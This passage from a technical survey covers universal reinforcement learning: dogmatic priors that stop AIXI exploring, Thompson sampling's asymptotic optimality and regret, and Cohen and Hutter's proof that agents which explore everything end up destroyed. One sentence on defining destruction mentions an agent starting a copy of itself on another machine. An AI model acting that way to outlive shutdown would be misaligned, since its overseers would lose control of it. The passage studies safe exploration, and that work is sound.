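In the worked example, AIXI gave up on the doubtful action after some evidence against it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI may never explore at all. Under what they call a dogmatic prior, the agent follows an arbitrary computable policy $\pi$ because it expects a bad outcome if it deviates.

Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent departs from $\pi$, the reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior mixes $\nu$ and $\xi$ in the ratio $1:\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. It still gives every computable environment a weight above zero, so it is a legitimate prior for AIXI.

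While the agent follows $\pi$, the two components give every percept the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their weights, which remain

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\ \text{ for }\nu,\qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\ \text{ for }\xi.$$

Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent therefore stays with $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to yield more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell, so it keeps following a policy that it expects to earn 0.02 per step, even if another policy would earn 1.

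Only departing from $\pi$ could provide evidence against $\nu$, so after a million steps of following $\pi$ the agent believes in $\nu$ as strongly as it did at the start. A longer horizon doesn't lead it to explore either, because hell would last for the whole horizon.

In this way a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit lever, or in any loop of states, that gives some reward. It can also make AIXI worse than chance at predicting a sequence of bits. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right and the rest wrong, the agent follows it and gets a third of the available reward, while random guessing would get half. Leike and Hutter name two exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward does learn to predict sequences, because a threat about the more distant future does not affect its choices. Hutter's result for ergodic MDPs with a lengthening horizon also still holds, because no hypothesis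 in that class contains a permanent hell.

Leike and Hutter agree that the Turing machines behind such a prior are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of "natural" that would rule them out. Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no such ranking exists in the form he wanted. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with little overhead, but this test is weak. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run a program written for the reference machine. The overhead in the other direction depends partly on the length of the description of $\pi$, which is short for a policy like "do nothing". The test also requires a choice of reference machine.

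Passive prediction is much less sensitive to this choice, because the predictor's beliefs, unlike AIXI's, don't affect which data it gets. When a predictor only watches a computable sequence, using a different machine changes the bound on its number of errors by at most a constant.

### Optimality that any policy can have

The dogmatic prior also undermines balanced Pareto optimality, which the Bayes-optimal policy satisfies by definition under its own prior. In the class of all computable environments, a policy's score is its expected reward under a universal prior. Legg and Hutter had proposed this score as a measure of intelligence. AIXI gets the top score if its own prior is also used for scoring. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a different universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under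 a suitable scoring prior. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of prior.

For an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, there is a universal prior under which every policy is optimal. The universal machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's first $m$ actions with $m$ random bits, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward. This machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and a longer lifetime requires a different machine.

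Ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior weights, but Leike and Hutter call it trivial because every policy is Pareto optimal in this class. Their proof uses "buddy environments", which give high reward to a chosen policy and low reward to its rivals. Suppose a rival did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in one. Then the two policies take different actions after some history $h'$. A buddy environment for $\pi$ reproduces the percepts in $h'$, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, which contradicts the assumption.

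The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. The environment also needs only finitely many hidden states, so every policy is Pareto optimal even in much smaller classes. A policy that always takes the worst-looking action is as Pareto optimal as AIXI, because some environment in the class rewards that behaviour.

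### What the agent does learn

AIXI keeps one guarantee about learning that requires neither ergodicity nor a lengthening horizon. Leike proves that for any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)\to0$$

with probability 1 along the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$. The agent's forecast of what its own policy will earn becomes accurate. Hutter had proved a weaker version, in which the expected difference goes to zero.

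The proof starts from the fact that the mixture gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it, so the agent considers possible anything that can happen in the true environment. A 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that the two sets of forecasts merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event goes to zero as data accumulate. Discounted reward lies between 0 and 1, so its expected values under the two forecasts differ by at most this amount.

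The theorem compares $V^\pi_\xi$ with $V^\pi_\mu$, which may be far below the optimal value, $V^*_\mu$. An agent that underrates another policy has no reason to follow it, so it may never learn that policy's value. In the worked example, the agent that stopped exploring correctly predicts a reward of 1/2 at every step. After step 200 it still values trying the doubtful action at no more than 0.455, when the true value is 1. An agent with a dogmatic prior likewise learns to predict the results of obedience accurately but remains wrong about those of disobedience. Ergodicity would not strengthen the theorem, but together with a lengthening horizon it gives the agent a reason to try the alternatives.

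The data from one policy sometimes settle what another would have observed. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) defines this as the case where a randomised procedure can turn the first policy's history into a realistic history of the second in every possible world, without knowing which world is the true one. In the paper's example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent permanently chooses either to inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or to play with a random display whose odds it already knows.

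An agent that inspects can simulate everything it would have seen on the display, but an agent that plays cannot work out what the inspection would have shown, because an alarm that has been silent for a million steps may still ring at step two million. Any procedure for guessing the inspection's result is wrong at least half the time in some world. Viteri and colleagues also show that rewarding an agent for surprising observations doesn't solve the problem, since such an agent always chooses the display and can learn as little about the alternative as an agent with no curiosity.

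### Failure to learn or sensible caution

Leike and Hutter regard the end of exploration as a defect. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting early, while its beliefs still rest mostly on its prior, and the prior's biases persist because the agent then explores too little. They conclude that AIXI's remaining optimality properties are all either trivial or subjective. One remedy is Lattimore's BayesExp agent, which explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a slowly shrinking threshold. It is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever Turing machine defines the prior. But Leike and Hutter point out that it must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to lose a great deal of reward or be extremely dangerous.

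More recent work has proposed agents that explore, but it has not changed the conclusion about AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour, and suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts the total reward that would follow each action under its own policy. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed probability it picks an action at random.

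Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best available, if its settings suit that $\varepsilon$ and its class of predictors includes one that gives the true odds of its future rewards. They prove a similar result for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that also predicts its own behaviour. AIQI never stops exploring at random. In the worked example, if it had a 1% chance of choosing randomly between the two actions at each step, it would take the doubtful action at least once every 200 steps on average, even if that action were dangerous.

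Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given their proof that agents which explore enough to be asymptotically optimal end up destroyed or incapacitated under a mild assumption. Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) also describes AIXI's behaviour as the most rational available, even though it can be suboptimal. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) goes further. An open-minded agent is cautious because any new event might bring the lowest reward forever, and the paper uses this caution as a safety feature.

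There is a strong case for caution when trying an action can be fatal, but the worked example has no such danger, and the agent gives up a permanent doubling of its reward to avoid a one-time loss of half a unit. AIXI uses the same calculation in both situations, so whether its caution is sensible depends on its prior. An agent that has stopped exploring is also not necessarily safe. A dogmatic prior can make it follow any computable policy, including a reckless one, for as long as it expects the rewards to continue.

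## Thompson sampling in environments that need not be ergodic

A Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring once it expects further exploration to reduce its reward, and it may never find out that this expectation was wrong. An agent that draws its hypotheses at random from its posterior keeps trying those that its data haven't ruled out. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) extended this method, posterior sampling, which they call Thompson sampling, from MDPs to every countable class of environments, including classes with traps. They proved, without assuming ergodicity, that the agent eventually does about as well as it can from its current position. They also proved that its regret is sublinear, but only in environments where it can recover from its mistakes.

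### One draw per horizon

As in PSRL, the agent draws an environment $\rho$ from its posterior and follows the policy that is optimal for $\rho$. No resets mark the end of an episode, so the agent follows each policy for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, and then draws again. The tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero over time. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_t=1/t$, a policy drawn at step 100 lasts 459 steps and one drawn at step 1,000,000 lasts 1,375.

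The agent keeps to one policy for so long because some rewards appear only after a long run of apparently bad actions. Suppose it assigns 1% probability to the hypothesis that 29 such actions in a row unlock a reward. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would have to draw this one 29 times in a row, which has a probability of $10^{-58}$, whereas an agent that keeps to its policy needs to draw it only once.

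Thompson sampling also succeeds in the example where AIXI gives up on the doubtful action after a failure at step 100, while still assigning a probability of 1/103 to the action ever yielding a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, a Thompson sampler makes a new draw every 44 steps. If the action starts to yield a reward at step 200, each later draw has a 0.6% to 1% chance of making the agent try it. The agent finds the reward after about 110 draws on average, or some 5,000 steps, and then keeps collecting it. If the action never yields a reward, each failure makes further attempts rarer, but they never stop, because the action might still start to yield one later.

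### Why the value converges

The first theorem holds for every environment $\mu$ in the class and every discount function:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_T}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^{\pi_T}_\mu(h_t)\big]\to0,$$

where $\pi_T$ is the Thompson sampling policy and $h_t$ is the history before step $t$. This is asymptotic optimality in mean. Since the gap lies between 0 and 1, it is equivalent to the probability of a gap larger than any fixed size going to zero. Ortega and Braun had proved a related result in 2010, but only for finite classes and under conditions akin to ergodicity.

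Leike sorts the candidate environments into three groups. In the first group, each candidate's optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment, so the agent does well when it draws one. Candidates in the second group overestimate the reward available in the true environment. When the agent follows their policies, it gets less than they predicted and lowers their weight. Candidates in the third group underestimate the reward, and following their policies may teach the agent nothing, just as an agent that always takes the safe action never learns that the doubtful one has started to give reward. But whenever the agent draws from the first group, it earns more than the third group predicted and lowers that group's weight. Such draws keep happening because the true environment belongs to the first group and its posterior weight stays above zero.

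In a random environment, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, so Leike and colleagues use a different argument for the general case. The argument starts from the fact that each candidate's posterior weight converges with probability 1, and the true environment's weight does not converge to zero. From some step on, a finite set of candidates therefore holds all but a small share $\delta$ of the weight, and no weight in this set falls below some positive number $w_{\min}$.

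The agent also learns to predict the results of its own behaviour. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event. The average disagreement between the candidates and the mixture about what the agent will see is

$$F(h)=\sum_\rho w(\rho\mid h)\,D\big(\rho^{\pi_T},\xi^{\pi_T}\mid h\big),$$

where $\rho^{\pi_T}$ is the forecast of $\rho$ for an agent that follows $\pi_T$. The expected value of $F$ goes to zero because of the same theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that makes AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards accurate.

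AIXI's guarantee stops here, because accurate forecasts for one policy need not be accurate for another. A Thompson sampler, however, follows the optimal policy of each candidate in the finite set with probability at least $w_{\min}$ at every draw. If two candidates' predictions differ under one of these policies, they also differ under the agent's own behaviour, by at least $w_{\min}^2$ times as much. The weight is squared because a horizon that starts partway through one run extends into the next, so the agent has to draw the same candidate twice to follow its policy throughout. The differences under these policies therefore vanish when the difference under the agent's own behaviour does.

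Suppose, then, that $\mu$ and the sampled $\rho$ agree to within $3\beta$ about the values of both their optimal policies. It follows that

$$V^*_\mu=V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu<V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho+3\beta\le V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\rho+3\beta<V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu+6\beta.$$

The middle step holds because no policy does better in $\rho$ than $\pi^*_\rho$. The value of the agent's policy is therefore within $6\beta$ of the best possible in the true environment. The proof shows that this eventually holds with probability at least $1-6\delta$, for arbitrarily small $\beta$ and $\delta$. If $\beta$, $\delta$ and $w_{\min}$ are all 0.01, $F$ must first fall below $\delta\beta w_{\min}^2=10^{-8}$, and the gap is then less than 0.06 with probability at least 94%.

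### Traps don't count against the agent

The proof never requires the agent to return to an earlier state, but for the same reason the theorem does not protect against traps. Suppose again that the true environment is HeavenHell, with prior weight 0.4. The agent goes right, into hell, with probability 0.6, so its expected regret after $m$ steps is $0.6m$. The theorem still holds because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current position.

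Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. An asymptotically optimal agent must even explore them, in case one contains a large reward, which makes this kind of exploration dangerous.

### Mistakes that recur forever

Leike and colleagues show by example that an agent may keep making mistakes forever even when it can undo each one. In a home state, the agent receives a reward of 1/2 for each step it stays. It can also take a detour that gives no reward. After the first step of the detour, it can turn back or go on for one more step before returning home. In the true environment, going on never leads to a better state. But for every $k$, the class also contains an environment in which going on does lead to a better state after step $k$.

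The agent can never rule out from its data the environments in which the better state opens later, so it keeps drawing them and making the detour. After the first step, turning back at once is worth $\gamma/2$ under geometric discounting. The agent goes on instead, because there is a reward ahead in the environment it has drawn, but going on is actually worth at most $\gamma^2/2$. For $\gamma=0.9$, the gap is at least 0.045. With probability 1 this happens infinitely often, so Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues expect that an agent that made a new draw at every step could be strongly asymptotically optimal under strong conditions on the discounting, but Leike considers this very inefficient in practice.

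### Recoverability

To say anything about regret, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They call an environment recoverable if

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]\Big|\to0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Recoverability compares two agents in the same environment. One acts optimally from the start, and the other does as much lasting damage as it can until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values from step $t$ on goes to zero as $t$ grows. In HeavenHell, the difference is always 1. A fork whose two branches both give a reward of 1 per step is recoverable, even though the agent can never cross between them, because the condition compares values rather than states. The condition applies only to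 the true environment, so the other candidates in the agent's class may contain any number of traps.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting. Suppose again that state A gives reward 1 per step, state B gives none, and each attempt to return from B to A succeeds with probability 0.1. This MDP is ergodic, and an agent that has done its worst needs ten steps on average to get from B back to A. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma=0.99$, those steps always carry the same share of the remaining discount weight. The difference in value between this agent and one that has acted optimally is therefore 0.09 at every $t$, so the MDP is not recoverable. With a constant horizon, a recoverable environment has to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes, which most ergodic environments don't. A bandit is recoverable even then, because a wrong pull has no effect on later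 steps.

If the effective horizon grows without limit, a ten-step delay takes up a vanishing fraction of it. Every finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other is then recoverable, even if the agent only partly observes the state. The same reasoning applies to weakly communicating MDPs in the usual sense, since the agent soon leaves one-way states like C whatever it does.

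### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

The second theorem applies to any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean in a recoverable environment. Its regret is sublinear if the discounting meets three conditions:

- Every step has a weight above zero. Otherwise the agent may lose any amount of reward at the steps that don't count.
- The weights never rise. If they swung between high and low, the agent could afford costly mistakes whenever they were low.
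- The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If it grew in proportion, the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its whole life so far on a single stretch of exploration.

In most ergodic MDPs, the horizon therefore has to grow, but more slowly than time. Geometric discounting meets the three conditions but makes recoverability fail. The weights $1/k^2$ make these MDPs recoverable but violate the third condition, because the horizon is then proportional to the agent's age. Leike and colleagues give an example that works:

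$$\gamma_t=\frac{e^{-\sqrt t}}{\sqrt t},\qquad \Gamma_t\approx2e^{-\sqrt t}.$$

The horizon now grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$. For a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 940 steps at step 10,000, which is 9% of the agent's age, and about 9,200 steps at step 1,000,000, which is 0.9%. Over the same period, the loss from being in B instead of A falls from about 0.05 to 0.005.

The proof separates two reasons why an agent may earn less than a reference policy from step $t$ on. It may be in a worse position, or it may act worse from where it is. Recoverability makes the first loss vanish and asymptotic optimality the second. For any $\varepsilon$, there is thus a step $t_0$ after which the discounted average of the agent's future losses always stays below $\varepsilon$. A lemma based on earlier work by Hutter then leads to a bound on undiscounted regret per step:

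$$\frac{R_m}{m}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{t_0+1}{m}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}.$$

As $m$ grows, the second term goes to zero because $t_0$ is fixed, and the last term does too because the horizon grows more slowly than $m$. This leaves only $\varepsilon$, which can be as small as we like. With the discounting above, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $m=10^6$, the bound on total regret is about $t_0+19{,}400$. But the theorem gives no value for $t_0$, which may be far more than a million.

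Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose it must choose once between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by nothing, and a reward of 1/2 forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first option is worth 0.65 and the second 0.5. The optimal discounted policy takes the first option, and its regret after $m$ steps is $m/2-10$.

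### Other agents that learn in general environments

The agent that Lattimore and Hutter constructed in 2011 for deterministic computable environments keeps an ordered list of these environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its data were true. At each step $k$, it starts a burst of $\log k$ random actions with probability $1/k$, which comes to about 95 exploratory steps in the first million. The bursts grow longer than any fixed horizon, so one eventually follows the optimal policy by chance for long enough to expose a wrong model. But no burst lasts 459 steps until about step $10^{199}$, and with two actions, the chance that a burst of that length matches a given sequence is below $10^{-138}$.

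Optimism gives a much stronger guarantee in a finite class. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, use an agent that picks the environment with the highest achievable reward and follows its optimal policy until the data contradict it. If the environments are deterministic, the agent acts perfectly from some step on. Either the chosen environment is eventually refuted, which can happen only finitely often, or it keeps its promise, which was at least as good as the true optimum. With $N$ environments, the normalised value falls short by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most

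$$\frac{N\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps. For ten environments, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 4,600. Even so, the bound doesn't protect the agent from traps, since a wrong turn into hell counts as only one such step.

In random environments, candidates can rarely be ruled out with certainty from data. The agent therefore discards any candidate that assigns the history less than $z$ times the highest probability assigned by any candidate. With $N$ candidates, the agent eventually stays within any chosen distance of the optimum with probability at least $1-z(N-1)$, which is at least 99.1% for ten candidates and $z=0.001$. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to compact classes. In 2015 they returned to optimism in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, which considers an agent that can keep only a limited number of hypotheses.

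BayesExp explores for a whole effective horizon when it expects to learn enough from doing so. It is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments, but only if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. The theorem for Thompson sampling allows any discounting. However, BayesExp learns what would happen under every policy, while a Thompson sampler tries only policies that are optimal for some candidate environment and may never learn about the rest.

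*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* explains how Inq achieves strong asymptotic optimality. Inq considers "expeditions", which are plans of $m$ steps chosen to yield as much information as possible. At each step it takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information, up to a limit of $1/(m^2(m+1))$, which is 1 in 1,100 for a ten-step expedition. Because Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, it avoids the recurring dips in value that Thompson sampling has on the detour.

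Inq's prior has finite entropy, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. By then even the most informative expeditions would yield almost no new information, and the agent can predict the results of any plan within its horizon. This requires a bounded horizon, and the paper tentatively suggests that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

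| Agent | Environments | Convergence to the optimal value | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst explorer, Lattimore and Hutter | All deterministic computable ones | Weak (average over time) | Geometric |
| Optimistic agent, Sunehag and Hutter | Finite deterministic class | Exactly optimal after finitely many steps | Geometric |
| Optimistic agent, Sunehag and Hutter | Finite random class | To within any $\varepsilon$, with high probability | Geometric |
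| BayesExp | Any countable class | Weak (average over time) | Horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues | Any countable class | In mean | Any |
| Inq | All computable ones | Strong (with probability 1) | Bounded horizon |

The paper on Inq describes Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal too, but Leike and colleagues left that question open. The Inq paper also compares Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in simulated grids with a single source of reward. All three did about equally well on a 10 by 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse on a 20 by 20 grid, probably because its planner looked only six steps ahead. When it sampled an environment with the reward more than six steps away, it moved at random, while the other two agents kept heading for cells they had not visited.

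### No rate

None of the results for infinite classes in the table gives a convergence rate. In finite MDPs, posterior sampling has regret of order $\sqrt T$, but for infinite classes Leike and colleagues prove only that the gap and the regret per step go to zero. They think a concrete rate is probably impossible for such large classes.

For example, suppose that in every environment in a class, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and a code of $n$ actions, different in each environment, unlocks a reward of 1 forever. With two actions and $n=20$, an agent that considers all codes equally likely needs about half a million attempts on average to find the right one. With $n=100$, it needs more than $10^{29}$. If the class contains codes of every length, no fixed number of steps is enough for learning in every environment.

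Rates are possible in narrower settings. Leike cites a regret of order $m^{2/3}$ for agents that must learn which of countably many summaries of the history turns the environment into a communicating MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) bounds the number of steps at which an agent that combines Bayes-optimal actions with exploration falls well short of the optimum. These bounds are the best possible in the worst case and cover a very general class of history-based environments.

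Thompson sampling can also be much worse than the Bayes-optimal policy before it converges. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one lever always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, a Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma=0.99$ pulls only the first lever and loses 0.1 in 100 steps. A Thompson sampler that makes a new draw after each pull tries the others one by one and loses about 50. Thompson sampling can also explore very little when the class contains the agent's own mixture $\xi$, because the posterior weight of $\xi$ then always equals its prior weight. If this weight is 0.99, the agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy after 99% of its draws and explores only after the other 1%.

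The proofs require every candidate environment to have positive prior weight, so they don't cover continuous families. They do extend to games in which each player is part of the others' environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that Thompson samplers can learn to play any computable game without knowing its rules in advance. For any $\varepsilon$, the probability that a given player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the others goes to 1. A program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it cannot determine when an approximation is good enough.

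## Why agents that keep trying everything end up destroyed or disabled

Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq avoid AIXI's mistake of giving up on an action too early, because they never stop exploring. In a dangerous environment, continuing to explore ruins them. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020; later expanded with Catt) proves that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated, unless it finds a way to near-perfect reward. Catt writes of such an agent that "essentially it will die" (*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

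### Every event happens or moves out of reach

Let $\pi$ be a strongly asymptotically optimal policy for the class of all computable environments, and let the true environment $\mu$ belong to this class. Suppose also that the agent's value does not approach 1, the highest possible, which Cohen and Hutter call the No Heaven assumption. Then for every event $E$,

$$P^\pi_\mu\big(E\text{ happens or becomes inaccessible}\big)=1.$$

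An event $E$ is accessible if the agent keeps getting chances to cause it. More exactly, there must be a type of situation that recurs forever and that a program can recognise, and a computable $k$-step plan for acting in it. The plan must cause $E$ with probability at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ whenever the agent carries it out from such a situation, independently of earlier attempts. Otherwise, $E$ has become inaccessible.

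For example, a robot earns 1/2 per step by working. At any step it can press a red button instead, which gives no reward and has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. Here $k=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. According to the theorem, the robot will destroy itself with probability 1, unless something puts the button and all other means of destruction permanently out of its reach.

The theorem does not depend on how we define destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Cohen and Hutter even suggest using a particular person's judgment of the agent's history. Each definition has awkward cases. For example, an agent that starts a copy of itself on another machine before its own rewards stop may not have been destroyed.

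An agent is called incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible to it. An agent with no recognisable chance of this, even by trying, probably can't do much else either, because an agent with much power over its surroundings could usually find some way to destroy itself. There are harmless exceptions, such as an agent in an Atari game, which never had access to its own destruction.

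The theorem covers every event, not just the agent's destruction. A robot that keeps getting chances to burn down the factory will either burn it down or lose those chances. But the theorem does not constrain the agent when a chance comes only once, as at the fork in HeavenHell, because the agent cannot go to hell after the first step whatever it does.

### One more try might open heaven

Suppose the robot presses the button seven times, survives, and never presses it again. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the eighth press, then give a reward of 1 for that press and every step afterwards. A program can compute this environment by simulating the true one and counting the presses. The agent must therefore be asymptotically optimal in the second environment too.

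But the robot never makes the eighth press, so its history is equally probable in both environments. In the rival environment, it keeps earning 1/2 per step when a single press would be worth 1. The gap stays at least 1/2, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

The same argument works for any other number of presses, so the probability that the robot stops after exactly $n$ presses while the button stays within reach is zero for every $n$. Because $n$ takes only countably many values, the probability that it ever stops is also zero.

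Cohen and Hutter recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might always be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, and jump again after each failure it survived.

The argument extends by induction to plans of several steps. Suppose the robot destroys itself only if it presses the button three times in a row. It makes a first press infinitely often, as before. After each first press, there is a rival environment in which a second press would open heaven, so the robot must press a second time infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to the third press. Cohen and Hutter call the general result the Try Everything Lemma. For any computable plan, any number of steps $m$ and any recognisable situation that recurs forever, the agent follows the plan for $m$ steps from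 that situation infinitely often, with probability 1.

The rest is simple probability. If each attempt causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(E\text{ has not happened after }n\text{ attempts})\le(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Attempts that take several steps may overlap, but the agent makes infinitely many that don't, and counting only those is enough. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the robot's chance of survival is at most about 0.37 after 100 presses and 0.00004 after 1,000. For $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the bound takes a million presses to fall to 0.37. Since the number of presses has no limit, the chance of surviving them all is zero for any positive $\varepsilon$.

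### How soon

The theorem does not specify when the agent is destroyed. Lattimore and Hutter had described a strongly asymptotically optimal agent as one that must eventually stop exploring, which seems to contradict the lemma. A deterministic agent cannot meet both requirements, but a randomised one like Inq can, because its probability of exploring can go to zero slowly enough that it still explores infinitely often.

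If the robot presses the button with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it presses it about 14 times in its first million steps and has an 87% chance of surviving that long. Its chance of survival falls to 37% only after about $10^{43}$ steps. An agent that is certain to be destroyed eventually may therefore still survive for longer than we need it.

Where traps are common, an exploring agent can be disabled much sooner. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a simulated 10 by 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave an agent that entered it a reward of −30 per step forever. The agents explored until they fell into traps.

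### Agents that are only weakly optimal

Since weak asymptotic optimality concerns only the running average, a weakly optimal agent can ignore opportunities that become rare enough. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for such agents, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the opportunity for it comes up in a positive share of all steps in the long run.

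The robot may ignore the button forever if it can reach the button only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. But if it can reach the button once every 1,000 steps, it has to keep pressing, because ignoring the button would leave an average shortfall of at least $1/2\times1/1{,}000=0.0005$ in one of the rival environments.

The proof works for single actions but has a gap for longer plans. The induction requires the agent to be one action short of completing the plan in a positive share of all steps, but the proof shows only that this happens infinitely often. The conclusion still follows if the plan is short compared with the agent's horizon. For example, with $\gamma=0.99$, a heaven that starts after ten steps has a value of 0.90 at the outset, so an agent that earns 1/2 can't keep ignoring it.

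### The No Heaven assumption

Formally, the assumption is that, with probability 1,

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^\pi_\mu(h_t)<1.$$

The proof assumes that the agent's value does not approach 1. If it did, the agent would lose almost nothing by ignoring another possible environment where it could get a value of 1, and the proof would fail. The assumption is mild, because the agent can still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, provided that smaller rewards keep its value from approaching 1. It also holds whenever the true environment never gives a reward above 0.99, and the agent still has to consider environments that give 1.

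Designers could try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by promising an agent near-perfect rewards forever and enabling it to recognise the promise. The agent could then stop exploring, but Cohen and Hutter point out that this would be basically the same as freezing its policy. The promise also wouldn't help the asymptotically optimal agents they examined (Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling), because these try everything even when such rewards are available.

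### Is the demand too strong?

Some readers of the paper objected that asymptotic optimality requires success in every computable environment, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The rival environment in the proof is like this, since seven presses do nothing and the eighth leads to heaven. People are confident that the world doesn't work that way, and can do well without trying everything. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty also force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. A society that slowed research in a dangerous field would be choosing to give up knowledge.

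The argument does not require changing laws. Suppose that the agent need only allow for one alternative, in which the button is harmless and each press has a fixed 1% chance of opening heaven. If the agent's horizon grows without limit, heaven is worth the 100 presses it takes on average to open. A thousand failures would make this alternative very unlikely, but in the true environment a thousand presses would almost certainly destroy the robot. Even a robot that survived them could not stop pressing, because a thousand failures are also possible in the alternative, and strong asymptotic optimality must hold with probability 1.

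An agent with a good model of its environment could avoid this problem by exploring only where it expects no lasting harm, much as in Kosoy's expanding safety envelope. Similarly, someone who tries a new food doesn't know whether they will like it, but is confident that it won't kill them. The agent would have to give up asymptotic optimality, since it would never try anything that it could not use its model to show was safe.

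A Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, can stop exploring when the risk seems too great, but its judgement of the risk depends on its prior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* notes that the prior may steer AIXI into traps as well as away from them. Cohen thinks that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that we can't count on it to get the balance right. The grid experiment didn't test this, because it included no purely Bayes-optimal agent.

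Cohen thinks that exploration isn't safe and that an agent should leave it to a person or another trusted party. Mentee, the agent that Cohen and Hutter propose, is based on this idea. The strongest guarantee they know of for general environments that doesn't doom the agent is that it will do at least as well as a mentor.

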